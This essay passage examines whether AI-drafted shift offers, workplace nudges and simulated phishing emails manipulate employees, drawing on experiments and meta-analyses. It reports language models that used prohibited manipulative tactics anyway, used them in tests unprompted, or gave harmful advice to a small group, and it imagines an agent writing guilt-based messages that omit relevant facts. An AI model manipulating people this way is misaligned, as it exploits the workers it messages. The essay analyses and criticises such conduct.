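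Klenk's definition allows for advertising that isn't manipulative. He describes a marketer who puts up a poster setting out the actual benefits of a new medicine. The marketer needn't care about the goals of everyone who walks past, as long as he chose the poster because it informs them. But suppose he had tested it against a picture of a smiling grandmother, and would have used the picture if it had sold more. Under Klenk's definition, he would then be manipulating the people who walk past, even though they would read the same true facts.

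Klenk can accept that because he treats "manipulative" as a morally neutral word. Under his definition, calling the care company manipulative doesn't criticise it, and a critic still has to show what it did wrong. Most people who make the accusation mean it partly as a criticism, so for them the definition is too broad.

His idea is more convincing as an answer to the narrower question of what state of mind manipulation requires. Indifference can replace an intention to mislead or pressure, but the message must still distort the target's decision or exploit a known weakness. The baker's photograph does neither, and neither does the honest shift offer, however it was selected. The guilt text is manipulative if it leads Ruth to give her colleagues' difficulties more weight than they deserve, or if it works because the system has found an appeal she can't bear to refuse. The company can't rebut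 the charge of manipulation by saying that nobody planned this, because nobody tried to prevent it.

Some carers who receive guilt texts would have been glad to work a Sunday shift anyway, so they lose nothing, but only by luck. Thomas Nys and Bart Engelen, as summarised by Jongepier and Klenk, think there is cause for concern even when users' and designers' aims happen to align, because designers are typically indifferent to what users want.

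### When the model writes out a plan

So far we have treated the system as little more than a device for counting acceptances, but the language model that drafts the messages may do something closer to planning. Suppose that before writing to Ruth, it produces a few lines of reasoning: she tends to accept when colleagues are short-handed, her children are probably in bed by nine, and it is better not to mention the agency worker. If a manager had written this in a notebook, hardly anyone would doubt his intention.

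Models call for more care for two reasons. First, the written plan may not have produced the message, since a model trained on human writing can generate plausible plans whether or not they guide what it does next. Second, even a plan that does guide it may not amount to intention. *The Ethics of Generative AI* points out that planning abilities make systems appear to pursue goals, but this doesn't mean they have the mental states of human agents.

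Researchers can test the first doubt by deleting the plan's line about the agency worker to see whether she still appears in the message, or by blocking the guilt appeal to see whether the model finds another way to the same goal. If the plan reliably controls the message, and the model changes its methods when one fails, the model has much of what people ordinarily mean by intention. It might still have no experiences, but the charge of manipulation doesn't seem to depend on that.

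In 2022 Klenk saw an obstacle in principle to machines influencing people without manipulating them, because most AI systems could not grasp causation, let alone what it is for something to be a reason. That objection is now much weaker, since the models in Wei and colleagues' simulated trials recognised the prohibited tactics and used them anyway. It is much harder to deny that such a system has intentions than to deny it of a bandit algorithm choosing among fixed texts. The same ability also removes an excuse for manipulation, because a model that can tell reasons from tricks can also screen out the tricks if someone sets it to do so.

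### Who is responsible for the guilt messages?

Jongepier and Klenk summarise another chapter, by Massimiliano Cappuccio, Constantine Sandis and Austin Wyatt, on online manipulation by systems that maximise engagement. The three regard such manipulation as an emergent phenomenon, more like collective action than something traceable to one agent's intentions. This fairly describes how guilt came to dominate Ruth's offers. But people can often foresee emergent results. A depot manager who sends out sixty lorries at eight every morning should expect a traffic jam, even though no driver intends one.

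The provider could have foreseen that a model told only to raise acceptances would sometimes draft appeals to guilt or fear, even if it could not have foreseen what would work on Ruth. Google DeepMind's model used manipulative tactics in tests without being told to. A careful provider would run a similar test on shift offers before selling the system for that purpose, tell customers the results, and give them a readable record of what the system sends. If the provider sells "maximise acceptance" as a ready-made setting, it bears more of the responsibility, because it has helped to choose the measure.

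Most of the responsibility lies with the operator, particularly whoever chose the acceptance rate as the only goal. Suppose this was the operations director. He knew that the messages would go to low-paid staff whose managers control their hours, and that the measure would count a reluctant yes the same as a willing one. He could see the danger without understanding bandit algorithms, because anyone who has set a sales target knows that some people will meet it by methods nobody would have approved.

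Due care would have required him to rule out some kinds of appeal at the start, have someone review the winning messages, and ask carers later whether they regretted accepting. The review need not take long if the system reuses a few dozen texts. If it writes a new one for every carer, the reviewer has to take a sample, which can easily miss a tactic used on only a few people. A random sample of 50 has a 92 per cent chance of including at least one message that plays on guilt if 5 per cent of all messages do, but only a 64 per cent chance if 2 per cent do. Williams and colleagues' model gave its harmful advice only to a similarly small group. The reviewer would do better to start with the messages sent to carers whose acceptance rates have risen most.

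A company that did all this might still occasionally send Ruth a manipulative text. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that an algorithm might be called manipulative if its designer took too little care to avoid manipulation. By that standard, an occasional lapse would be an accident, as long as the company stopped the message once it found out. The company would still owe Ruth an apology if she had lost a Sunday because of the message.

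So far no manager has read the results. Suppose that in the third month a rota manager opens the system's report and sees that acceptances have risen from 20 to 29 per cent, with the most successful texts listed underneath. If he reads them and leaves the system running, he can no longer say that nobody chose the guilt messages, because he has chosen to keep them. He is in nearly the same position as his rival. If he looks only at the percentage, he is less to blame, but a jump of that size should make him ask what changed.

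If he has no power to alter the goal, he should report the problem, and a director who ignores the report becomes more culpable. *The Ethics of Generative AI* warns that people may treat these systems as collaborators, defer to their "judgments" and become less vigilant as a result. A rota manager could easily defer in this way, since the acceptance figures are good evidence of what works, though not of what is fair to the staff.

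A bandit algorithm predicts only a likely rate of acceptance. A model that reasons in words may predict that Ruth will feel guilty, and people may reasonably describe what it does as manipulation. But it can't compensate her or change the company's policy, and blaming it would help the people who can do those things avoid responsibility. Its written reasoning is more useful as evidence against them. If the log mentions leaving out the agency worker, a company that stores the log but never reads it can't claim that the omission was impossible to foresee.

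## When does a workplace nudge become manipulation?

Calling a message a nudge doesn't settle whether it manipulates. A director who had read the system's logs and still wanted to defend its messages would probably call them nudges, because the word has a good reputation. Several governments run "nudge units", and Thaler and Sunstein recommend nudging to employers too.

### Five kinds of nudge

Sunstein (2024) counts reminders, warnings, default rules and information disclosure as nudges. A satnav is also a nudge, because the driver can ignore the route it suggests. Employers mostly use five kinds, which work in different ways.

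An information nudge gives people a fact they lacked, or puts a familiar one in a form they can use. A payslip might show the €40 that Ruth would have received this month if she had joined the pension scheme. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the choice of facts can steer people, even when a nudge looks like rational persuasion. Nutrition labels, for example, may lead shoppers to think about health rather than taste. Similarly, a payslip that shows the €40 but not the age at which Ruth could draw the money may lead her to think about the amount rather than the wait.

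A default is what happens if someone does nothing. Employees are much more likely to save for retirement when their employer enrols them and lets them opt out. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) lists several explanations for why defaults work. People may leave a default alone because changing it takes effort, read it as a recommendation or as a sign of what most people do, or use it as the reference point for judging the alternatives. These explanations differ morally because only some involve thinking about the choice. An employee might stay in the scheme because she takes the default as her employer's advice, or because she never opened the letter.

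Framing means describing the same facts in different words, as when a surgeon quotes the survival rate instead of the death rate. It often works because people dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain.

Social comparison tells people what others do. *Salvaging the concept of nudge* (Saghai, 2013) discusses a campaign that told students in Montana, accurately, that 81 per cent of them had four or fewer alcoholic drinks a week. The campaign corrected a mistaken belief about how much other students drank, and presumably also appealed to the wish to fit in. At work, a message such as "Nine in ten of your team have finished the security course" could do both, and the wish to fit in will be stronger if the manager can see who has not finished.

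A reminder helps a person remember something they already meant to do. A single text about an unfinished form is among the most innocent kinds of influence. The twentieth text may work by nagging instead, because by then the person may fill in the form just to stop the texts.

### The defence of nudging

Thaler and Sunstein argue that people often decide through inertia or mental shortcuts and end up with results they regret. Whoever arranges the options, the "choice architect", can lead them to better results while leaving them free to choose otherwise. Thaler and Sunstein call this libertarian paternalism.

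Saghai points out that this defence covers only nudges that benefit the person nudged, judged by what she would want if she were well informed. Many nudges have another purpose. A health insurer that gives patients the unbranded version of a drug by default does so mainly to save money. The pension reminder may qualify as libertarian paternalism, but the money-saving shift offers can't.

Defenders of nudging also argue that some framing is unavoidable. A cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level, and a surgeon who gives both the survival rate and the death rate has to say one first. Since people will be influenced either way, these defenders doubt that choosing the influence deliberately is manipulative.

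People can't avoid all non-rational influence, but it doesn't follow that others may use it on them deliberately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the case of Jones, who is travelling to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. He uses this as cover to shove a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. The crowding made some bumping inevitable, but it doesn't excuse the shove.

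The argument from unavoidability shows that critics can't object merely to a choice architect influencing people. They have to say what is wrong with the particular influence. The argument works best for things that must be laid out somehow, such as a cafeteria counter or an enrolment form. It is weaker for a text message sent to Ruth at ten at night, because the company could send her nothing, or send everyone just the hours and the pay.

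The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch conclude that shaping people's choices, even for their own benefit, can be "alarmingly intrusive". A passage that appears to be theirs, quoted by Collins in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, compares a driver who wears a seat belt only because the law will punish her otherwise with someone who brushes his teeth because of a subliminal message. The driver has fewer options, but she still makes her own assessment of them. Nudging may therefore not be the gentle alternative to giving orders that some employers think it is. A published rota that made every carer work one Sunday in six would leave Ruth less choice than the shift offers do, but it would not play on her conscience, and she could argue against it at a staff meeting.

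### Where to draw the line

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers do not agree on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative. Several have proposed a general test instead.

One proposal is that a nudge is acceptable if people can easily resist it. Thaler and Sunstein count something as a nudge only if it is easy to avoid, but admit that they have no clear definition of "easily avoided". Saghai supplies one. He argues that a nudge preserves freedom of choice only if it leaves the person's options intact and she could refuse without effort if she didn't want to comply. She must be able to notice the pressure and hold back the impulse it triggers, and her circumstances must not make either much harder.

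A nudge can be easy to refuse and still change what many people do, partly because people with firm preferences tend to notice when something is steering them away from what they want, while people who don't much mind go along with it. Saghai accepts that his test does not apply to someone with no relevant preferences, because it makes no sense to ask whether she could have refused if she hadn't wanted to comply. Some of the 600 staff outside the pension scheme may have no such preferences because they have never thought about pensions.

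The test does apply to Ruth's shift offers, because she knows that she wants her Sundays at home. She can understand the offer and type "no". But the system has learned to write to her late in the evening, when she is tired and refusing takes more effort, so the offers come close to failing Saghai's last condition.

De Marco and Douglas argue in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* that a nudge can be easy to resist without being transparent, contrary to a common assumption. For example, a diner who dislikes fruit will walk past apples placed at eye level without noticing that anyone arranged them. If they are right, an employer can't defend a secret nudge just by showing that staff could easily resist it, since people may have other reasons for wanting to know about it.

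Another proposal is publicity. In their book *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein borrow the philosopher John Rawls's principle that a government should not adopt a policy it would be unable or unwilling to defend in public. The philosopher Luc Bovens, quoted by Bruns and colleagues, goes further and wants nudges to be transparent enough that "everyone can unmask the manipulation if they wish to do so". In 2011, a committee of the House of Lords, the British parliament's upper chamber, took a position between the two. It preferred that governments tell people about a nudge directly, but thought it enough if a perceptive person could recognise the nudge for themselves.

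Asking whether managers would publicise a nudge is a good practical check. Few would pin up a notice saying "we text Ruth about her short-handed colleagues because she finds it hard to refuse". But the check relies on embarrassment, so it doesn't restrain managers who feel none. It may also be too easy to pass. A company can disclose in its staff handbook that it "uses behavioural science in its communications" without telling Ruth anything about the texts she gets.

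Hanna (2015), in *Libertarian Paternalism, Manipulation, and the Shaping of Preferences*, looks instead at how a nudge affects people's thinking. On Hanna's view, manipulation typically worsens people's deliberation, so that they act on bad reasons or give too little weight to relevant ones. Most of the nudges that Thaler and Sunstein favour are not manipulative by this standard. A reminder can improve deliberation, and the true figure about student drinking corrected an error.

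Defaults are harder to judge, because someone who stays in a pension scheme through inertia may not have deliberated at all. Hanna compares her with how she would otherwise have decided, and her thinking is no worse than if she had ignored a blank form. But Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, treats influence as manipulative if it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection, and a default that relies on people not opening their letters engages it very little. His wording implies a comparison with how a person ought to be able to decide.

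Hanna's comparison seems more useful at work, since hardly anyone reflects enough on a form from the personnel department. It also explains why a message might be manipulative even if anyone could refuse it and the company would happily publish it. Ruth can turn down "Only two places left" as easily as any other text, but it gives her a bad reason to accept.

### Do nudges still work when people know about them?

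Bovens suspected that nudges "work best in the dark". If so, an employer would have to choose between being open and being effective.

In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) tested whether warning people about a default stops it from influencing them. The participants, who were mostly well educated, filled in a hypothetical form stating which treatments they would want if they were dying and too ill to speak. Some received forms with the answers already ticked in favour of comfort, others in favour of prolonging life. Among people who didn't know about the defaults, 46.9 per cent chose comfort on the comfort form and 30.2 per cent on the other, a gap of about 17 points. Among people who read a warning first, the figures were 50.7 and 41.2 per cent, a gap of about 10 points. The warning therefore reduced the default's effect but didn't remove it.

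The warning also said that other participants had received the opposite default, so nobody could take the ticks as advice. The researchers suspect that the effect would have lasted better if people had learned that experts chose the default for their benefit. Some participants learned about the default only afterwards and then filled in a blank form. The gap between the two groups was still 11 points, so telling people later and letting them choose again did not undo most of the influence.

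Bruns and colleagues combined 23 publications that compared open nudges with covert ones. The open nudges changed behaviour slightly more, by 0.12 standard deviations. Some corrections for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, reduced this difference to about zero, while another raised it to 0.40. The difference also disappeared when the analysis included only studies with a no-nudge group. The safest reading is that disclosing a default does little to weaken its effect.

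That is good news for an employer who wants to enrol staff in a pension automatically and tell them so. It is much less informative about Ruth's messages, because defaults account for 88 per cent of the results and only two of the publications report field experiments. Nine results concern nudges that change the information people see, which is closer to what the care company does. Openness reduced the effect of those nudges by 0.06 standard deviations, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

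A nudge that still works after employees are told about it can be manipulative too, since nagging also works in the open. But these results weaken one excuse for secrecy, because employers have little evidence that a default must stay hidden to be effective.

### How much do nudges change?

The dispute might matter little if nudges barely worked. The best-known estimate of their effect comes from *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022), which pooled 447 results from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. That puts the average nudged person ahead of about 67 per cent of people who were not nudged. The paper also reported moderate publication bias.

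Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) thought the publication bias was severe. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, they reanalysed the same data with a method that averages several statistical models of how studies get published, and most of the effect disappeared.

| Kind of nudge | Average before correction | Average after correction |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 |
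| Information | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Structure (mainly defaults and the layout of options) | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Assistance (such as reminders) | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| All nudges about money | 0.23 | 0.00 |

The figure for structure is too uncertain to show whether such nudges work on average. The other figures are not very encouraging for a personnel department, since a pension reminder is a form of assistance and also concerns money. Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, describes a newer analysis with similar results. It combined 14 earlier meta-analyses, covering more than 1,600 studies and about 30 million people, and found a small positive average effect that was indistinguishable from zero after correction for publication bias.

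An average effect near zero can hide large effects from some nudges. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) reanalysed Mertens's data and objected that the corrected models assume true effects are spread symmetrically around their tiny average. Because that spread is wide, the models imply that many nudges backfired and were never published. The published results could also come from a lopsided spread, in which most nudges do almost nothing and a few have large effects. A method that doesn't assume symmetry gave an average effect of 0.37 for the positive results, though the plausible range ran from 0.14 to 0.60.

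This is a fair objection to the claim that nudges never work, but the 0.37 is easy to misread. It averages only the positive results, and an employer planning a nudge doesn't know in advance whether it will produce one. Data Colada, a blog by researchers who scrutinise behavioural science, argues that any average over such different interventions is meaningless. That seems right for the ethical question too, because each employee is subject to a particular nudge.

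For *RCTs to Scale* (2022), DellaVigna and Linos obtained all 126 trials that two large American nudge units had run, covering 23 million people. This avoided much of the problem of unpublished results. Nudges raised the share of people doing the desired thing by an average of 1.4 percentage points in these trials, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 per cent of the difference to selective publication, made worse by small samples.

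Among the 600 care workers outside the pension scheme, an 8.7-point increase would mean 52 new members and a 1.4-point increase would mean eight. The nine-point gain from guilt in the invented shift trial is therefore optimistic by the standards of ordinary nudges. Effects may also fade. *How Effective is Nudging in the Long Run?* (Mehic, 2026) found that nudges towards greener behaviour had significant effects for up to 60 days and more uneven results after that.

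A small effect doesn't make a manipulative nudge acceptable. If a misleading message changes the decisions of eight people in 600, those eight have as good a complaint as they would if the effect had been larger, and the company has also tried to mislead the other 592. Small effects also weaken the defence of such messages, because a manager who justifies a slightly underhand message by its benefits should expect those benefits to be small.

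### When the nudge adapts to the person

Most of these studies used fixed nudges, where everyone in the group got the same form or letter. Yeung (2017), in *‘Hypernudge’*, describes nudges that software keeps adjusting to the person. Her example of a fixed nudge is a speed hump, which slows an ambulance as much as a reckless driver. Google Maps is her example of an adaptive one, because when a driver ignores a suggested turn, the software works out a new suggestion from the driver's current position.

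According to Yeung, the software changes what a person sees in response to her behaviour. It also sends data back to the choice architect, who can store it and use it for other purposes, and refines its approach using trends across the whole population. The shift system does all three, and it leaves the company with a record of which appeals Ruth gives in to.

Yeung called such nudges "extremely powerful" in 2017, but that was mostly a prediction, and the evidence on personalised messages since then is mixed. Matching each person to the right nudge might make nudges more effective, and the wide spread of nudge effects is sometimes cited as evidence that it would. But that spread is between studies, which used different nudges for different purposes, so it is weak evidence of how much individuals differ.

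The tests for manipulation assume that there is one nudge to examine, so they work poorly even for a weak hypernudge. Faden and Beauchamp, on whose work Saghai builds, proposed judging for policy purposes whether the average person could easily resist an influence. That standard is sensible for a cafeteria but wrong for a message that the system sent to Ruth because she is worse than average at resisting it. Publicity also becomes harder, because the company can publish the rule by which the system picks messages but can't usefully publish thousands of messages. And a text that would not harm anyone's thinking on its own may do so as the fifteenth in a series from which the system has dropped every appeal Ruth managed to refuse.

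An adaptive system also uses an employee's refusal to help choose its next attempt, whereas an ordinary nudge ends when the employee says no.

Google Maps does this as well, and few people feel manipulated by it, I think because the driver chose the destination. The software keeps directing her there, but she can change it if she wants to go somewhere else. The shift system is just as persistent, but the company chose its goal.

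### When the nudger is the employer

A shop that nudges its customers also has interests that conflict with theirs, and nobody expects it to act only for the customers' benefit. Employers might claim the same freedom, but a customer can easily leave the shop, and the shop has no say in what happens to her afterwards.

Ruth depends on the company for her wages, her hours and her next reference. Even if the company is telling the truth when it says that carers can decline shifts without penalty, she can't check. She may remember a colleague who often said no and then got an awkward rota, and have no way of knowing whether the two were connected. So refusing may seem risky to her even if company policy makes it safe, and her answer depends on how risky it seems. Her dependence also means that a default, which would be at most a suggestion from a stranger, can look like an instruction when it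 comes from the person who decides her hours.

The company also knows more about her than most shops know about their customers. It has her age, pay, family circumstances, sickness record and working hours, most of which it needs to employ her. From these it can work out that she is short of money in the last week of the month, or that she has just finished a run of nights. An employee who gave her children's names to arrange parental leave has not agreed to the company mentioning them when it wants something from her. Yeung's point about stored data also applies, because a record of who accepts Sunday shifts could reach a manager deciding on promotions. Once staff suspect that, every offer carries an implied threat.

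Yeung argues that notice and consent don't settle whether hypernudges are legitimate, even for ordinary users of online services. Consent is an even weaker safeguard when an employer asks for it. A new carer who finds a clause about "personalised communications" in her contract will sign it along with everything else. In its 2020 guidelines on consent, the European Data Protection Board considers it unlikely that employees can freely refuse such a request.

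Consent can still count for something if carers are free to refuse. The company could let them switch off personalised offers in the app, keep their choice from their managers, and send those who opt out the same shifts in plain wording. It could also negotiate the rules with a union or staff council, whose members can ask awkward questions with less risk than a care assistant acting alone. A collective agreement gives the employer permission from people who were in a position to withhold it, though it doesn't prove that every carer is happy with the messages.

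### Uber's messages to its drivers

The best-documented case of a company nudging its workforce predates language models. In 2017 the journalist Noam Scheiber described in *The New York Times* how the ride-hailing company Uber influenced its drivers. Uber treated them as independent contractors, so it had to persuade them to work at particular times because it couldn't order them to.

When drivers tried to log off, Uber's app often told them that they were close to an earnings target. One message read "You're $10 away from making $330 in net earnings" and asked whether the driver was sure he wanted to go offline. It had two buttons, "Go offline" and "Keep driving", with the second already highlighted. The target was sometimes an arbitrary sum and sometimes what the driver had earned by the same point a week earlier. The app also offered drivers their next fare before the current trip had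 ended. Drivers complained that this left them no chance to stop, and Uber added a pause button. Some local managers, knowing that most of their drivers were men, texted them under a woman's name.

Uber replied, correctly, that any driver could stop work at the tap of a button. This meets the first half of Saghai's test, since no option disappeared. But the tests give different results for different tactics. Messages from the invented woman deceived drivers about who was writing, and it is hard to imagine Uber telling them so. The queue of fares worked like a default, and the pause button made it easier to resist. The earnings message was accurate, but $330 was nobody's goal until the app mentioned it, so it only seemed to give a tired driver a reason to carry on. If he had set himself that target in the morning, the same words would have been a helpful reminder.

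Uber's interests also diverged from its drivers'. More drivers on the road meant shorter waits for passengers, which was good for Uber, but it could mean fewer fares for each driver.

Scheiber also reported that Uber's rival Lyft tested two ways of getting new drivers to move from quiet periods to busy ones. It showed one group how much more they could earn by switching to, say, Friday night, and another how much they were losing by staying with Tuesday morning. Both messages described the same difference in earnings. The loss version worked better, but Lyft decided not to use it. A company can evidently test two messages and still choose the less effective one, but the care company's software leaves out that step.

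Uber needed staff to think up its prompts, but a scheduling agent like Enginehire's may not. Sales pages don't show how often such agents use guilt or invented targets. Employers who hold the message logs are in the best position to find out.

### The pension reminder and the shift offers

A monthly pension reminder is a nudge, not manipulation, when it states the employer's contribution, tells staff they can join or leave at any time, and links to the form. Staff can easily ignore it, the company could post it openly on the noticeboard, and it helps people think about a decision they may have been putting off.

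Ruth's version adds the question of whether she wants her children to have to support her when she is old. Whether that worsens her thinking depends on whether her state pension would cover her basic needs, which the company should have checked. If it wouldn't, the question bluntly raises a real consideration. If it would, the question suggests a danger that hardly exists, and the reminder becomes manipulative although every statement in it is true. Either way, the company chose the question by looking up her family circumstances, and it would be reluctant to explain that to her. Her gain from joining may make this easier to forgive, but it doesn't change how the message works.

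It would be better for the company to ask all 600 people to tick "yes", "no" or "ask me again in six months", next to a short table of what they would pay and receive. This needs no family data. It would overcome inertia, which is probably the main obstacle, and the colleague who is clearing his debts could say no once and hear nothing more until he asks. Automatic enrolment would bring in more people, and it would be defensible with a clear letter and an easy way out, but it would also enrol anyone in his position who didn't read the letter.

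The shift offers are manipulation. A single text saying that the team will be short on Sunday might not be, if a rota manager sent it to everybody. But Ruth receives a series of messages that the system has tailored to her. They arrive when she is tired, come from an employer she can't easily refuse, and describe a shortage that the agency worker would partly fill. They lead her to give her colleagues' difficulties more weight than the facts support. The company gains from this and she loses her Sunday, so the company can't use the libertarian paternalist's defence. It also can't appeal to her freedom to decline, because the system searches for whatever makes declining hardest for her.

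The company could still ask for help on Sundays. It could send every available carer the same offer during the day, stating the hours, the pay and that an agency will cover the shift if nobody wants it, and treat no reply as a no. If too few accept, the company has learned that its staff don't think a Sunday shift is worth working at the normal rate, and it can offer more.

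## Do simulated phishing attacks make staff safer?

The company defends the bonus email by arguing that the lie protects people. It can't call the email a helpful reminder, because every part of it is false. Whether such lies protect people is largely a factual question, and researchers have tested it on tens of thousands of employees.

### How a simulation works

An employer usually buys simulations from a security-training firm, which supplies a library of fake emails. The security team picks one and sets the company's spam filter to let it through, so the test can't show whether a real attack would have reached anyone. Security teams use the word "lure" for the story meant to make people act, which in Ruth's case is the Christmas bonus.

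The link leads to a harmless imitation of a criminal's website. Some employers count a click as a failure, while others count only entering a password. Anyone who fails is normally shown a training page that tells them the email was a test, points out the signs they missed and may include a video or quiz. Researchers call this embedded training. The software records who clicked, who entered a password and who reported the email as suspicious, and some employers also tell managers who failed. The security team sends another fake email a few weeks later and compares the results.

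With this design, only employees who click get the lesson. If one in ten clicks, the other nine learn nothing and may never know there was a test.

### What a click rate measures

Click rates depend heavily on what the fake email says. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed ten fake emails that UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system, sent to its staff. Only 1.8 per cent of recipients clicked on a message telling them to reset their email account, but 30.8 per cent clicked on one about holiday policy. If Ruth's employer sent its 2,000 staff the holiday email in January and the account email in June, and got the same rates, clicks would fall from about 616 to 36 even if no one had learned anything.

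The US standards agency NIST publishes a scale for rating how hard phishing emails are to detect. An email is harder to detect if it has few visible faults, such as spelling mistakes or odd web addresses, and if its story fits the recipient's normal work. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested the scale at an American financial technology firm. Staff clicked on 7.0 per cent of the easy emails, 8.7 per cent of the medium ones and 15.0 per cent of the hard ones. Rozema and Davis point out that a company with a target click rate of, say, 2 per cent may be able to meet it just by sending easy emails.

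A falling click rate is weak evidence that training works unless the employer also tracks untrained staff who receive the same lures. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness (2025)* describes a year of monthly tests with more than 13,000 emails. The researchers took their baseline in January, before any mandatory training. No participant saw the same email twice, so any change after January could partly reflect the choice of lures.

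The click rate for a single test can also make a workforce look safer than it is. At UC San Diego Health, 9.7 per cent of staff clicked in the first month, but after eight months 56 per cent had clicked at least once. Someone who ignores the first fake email may have been careful, busy or uninterested in its subject.

### Trained and untrained staff compared

Early laboratory studies suggested that embedded training worked. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, then tested it for 15 months, starting in July 2019, at a large company with businesses in logistics, finance, transport and IT. The company sent eight fake emails to each of 14,733 employees. Only a randomly chosen half saw a training page whenever they did something dangerous, such as entering a password.

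The staff who could see the training page did worse than the other half. They took the dangerous action 2,730 times, compared with 2,155, and 801 of them clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647. One reason may be that some thought the page had blocked a real attack. In a survey at the end, 43 per cent of the respondents who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40 per cent chose the statement "the company is protecting me from bad emails". This explanation is tentative because only 151 people completed the survey. The company also didn't make anyone read the page.

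Ho and colleagues' trial was larger and had a slightly better result for training. A hospital system randomly divided 19,789 staff into five groups and ran eight monthly tests in 2023. People in the control group who clicked saw only an error message. The other four groups saw different training pages, some interactive and some tailored to the email the person had just fallen for. On average, the trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. At a company with 2,000 staff, that would mean about 34 fewer clicks per test.

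One reason for the small effect is that few people studied the training pages. More than half of the visits ended within ten seconds, and people completed the training in only 24 per cent of them. Staff who completed an interactive lesson were 19 per cent less likely to click on a later simulated phishing link than those who were offered one but didn't finish it. The lesson may have taught them something, or careful people may be more likely to finish a quiz. Ho and colleagues favour the first explanation, because people who completed a static page showed no such improvement. But answering every question takes more persistence than scrolling to a button, so the people who finished interactive lessons may have differed from those who finished static pages.

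Proofpoint, whose platform the hospital system used, has an interest in the result. In discussing the trial, it cites research in which people learned more from human tutors, or from working together, than from studying alone. That may be right, but it supports a different kind of training from the page that appears after a click.

Rozema and Davis tested training given before the fake email. Between December 2024 and April 2025, their firm randomly assigned 12,511 staff to a video course, the same course with interactive exercises, or no course until after the study. Everyone then received one fake email within three months. Trained staff clicked 10.5 per cent of the time and untrained staff 9.8 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. But the untrained group had only 462 people, because the firm had to train nearly everyone for legal reasons, so the study couldn't reliably detect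 a benefit of one or two percentage points. Its result is therefore compatible with the hospital trial. Training may also have reduced clicks on the hard emails and increased them on the easy ones, but that finding depends on even fewer untrained people.

The longest record comes from a university that sent its staff 17 fake phishing emails between 2016 and early 2020. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed the logs of 19,341 employees. Of those who clicked on one email, 20 per cent clicked on the next, compared with 9 per cent of those who hadn't clicked. Most of this gap seems to reflect lasting differences between people. After adjusting for these differences, the researchers estimate that clicking and then seeing the training page raised a person's chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

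The study was not a randomised trial, and everyone who clicked saw a page, so the researchers can't tell whether the click or the page caused the harm. They found that the effect largely disappeared after pages that explained the emotional pull of the email or urged people to report such emails. But each lure had its own page, and there were only 17 pairs, so it is hard to separate the effect of a page's design from the effect of the email before it.

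Explaining the test to everybody afterwards is more promising. The University of South Florida (2025) reports that, in three large experiments by its researchers, employees learned better when even those who had passed got a follow-up message. The researchers also warn that people caught in the act may feel exposed and become defensive. A message to everyone avoids that and reaches the nine in ten who would otherwise hear nothing.

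### Deception, lesson or reminder?

Most of these trials can't show whether deceiving staff makes them safer. In the first Lain trial and the hospital trial, the control group received the same fake emails on the same schedule, so the comparison tests only the training page. To test the deception, researchers need a group that receives no fake email before the final test.

Baillon, de Bruin and colleagues (2019), in *Informing, simulating experience, or both*, had such a group. In late 2015 they randomly assigned 10,929 employees of the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, by work unit, to four groups. One group received three honest emails with illustrated advice on phishing. Another received a fake email about recovering lost passwords, followed the same day by a short message revealing the trick to everyone in the group. A third group received both the fake email and the advice, and the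 fourth received neither. Forty days after the first fake email, they sent a second one to all four groups.

In the group with no preparation, 22 per cent gave away a password, compared with 16 per cent after honest advice, 14 per cent after the fake email and 13 per cent after both. Honest advice alone therefore lowered the rate by 6 percentage points, most of the 8-point reduction that the fake email achieved.

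Across the whole ministry, the difference in lost passwords between the fake email and the advice was small enough to be chance. But one division had posted a notice about the first fake email, which alerted staff in every group. With that division excluded, the fake email prevented about three more lost passwords per hundred staff than the advice did, a statistically significant difference. This is the best evidence here that deception adds protection, though excluding the division also made the groups less alike.

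The ministry's fake email may have worked because it led staff to see phishing as a threat to themselves, or because they paid more attention to the message revealing the trick than to the advice. Baillon and colleagues suggest that staff may also have become careful because they realised their employer could see who gave away a password.

In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effect of the training content from the effect of being reminded about phishing. Over six weeks in 2021, a large Swiss company sent three simulated phishing emails to 4,554 staff. Some of those who entered their details saw a training page. Others got no page but were sent an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that another failure would mean compulsory training. A control group received no follow-up. The table covers people who fell for at least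 one email.

| After a failed test | People | Fell for two emails | Fell for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| No response | 127 | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Training page | 151 | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Warning copied to manager | 136 | 14.0% | 1.5% |

The warning worked about as well as the lesson. In interviews, several staff said they had closed the training page as soon as they realised the email was a test. They already knew the signs of phishing but hadn't been thinking about them while working through a full inbox. Lain and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the periodic reminder.

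The percentages who fell for all three emails represent only ten, one and two people. Every reminder also came with a lesson or a threat, so the trial is better evidence that the lesson adds little than that reminders work on their own. Staff who got the warning may have been more worried about their manager than about criminals.

If the benefit does come from reminders, an employer may not need to deceive anyone to get it. Lain and colleagues suggest replacing surprise tests with drills, in which the email says it is a phishing exercise and asks the reader to practise reporting it. Fire drills changed in the same way, from surprise tests to scheduled exercises. None of these trials compared an announced drill with a surprise one, the comparison an employer most needs.

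### Phishing emails written by AI

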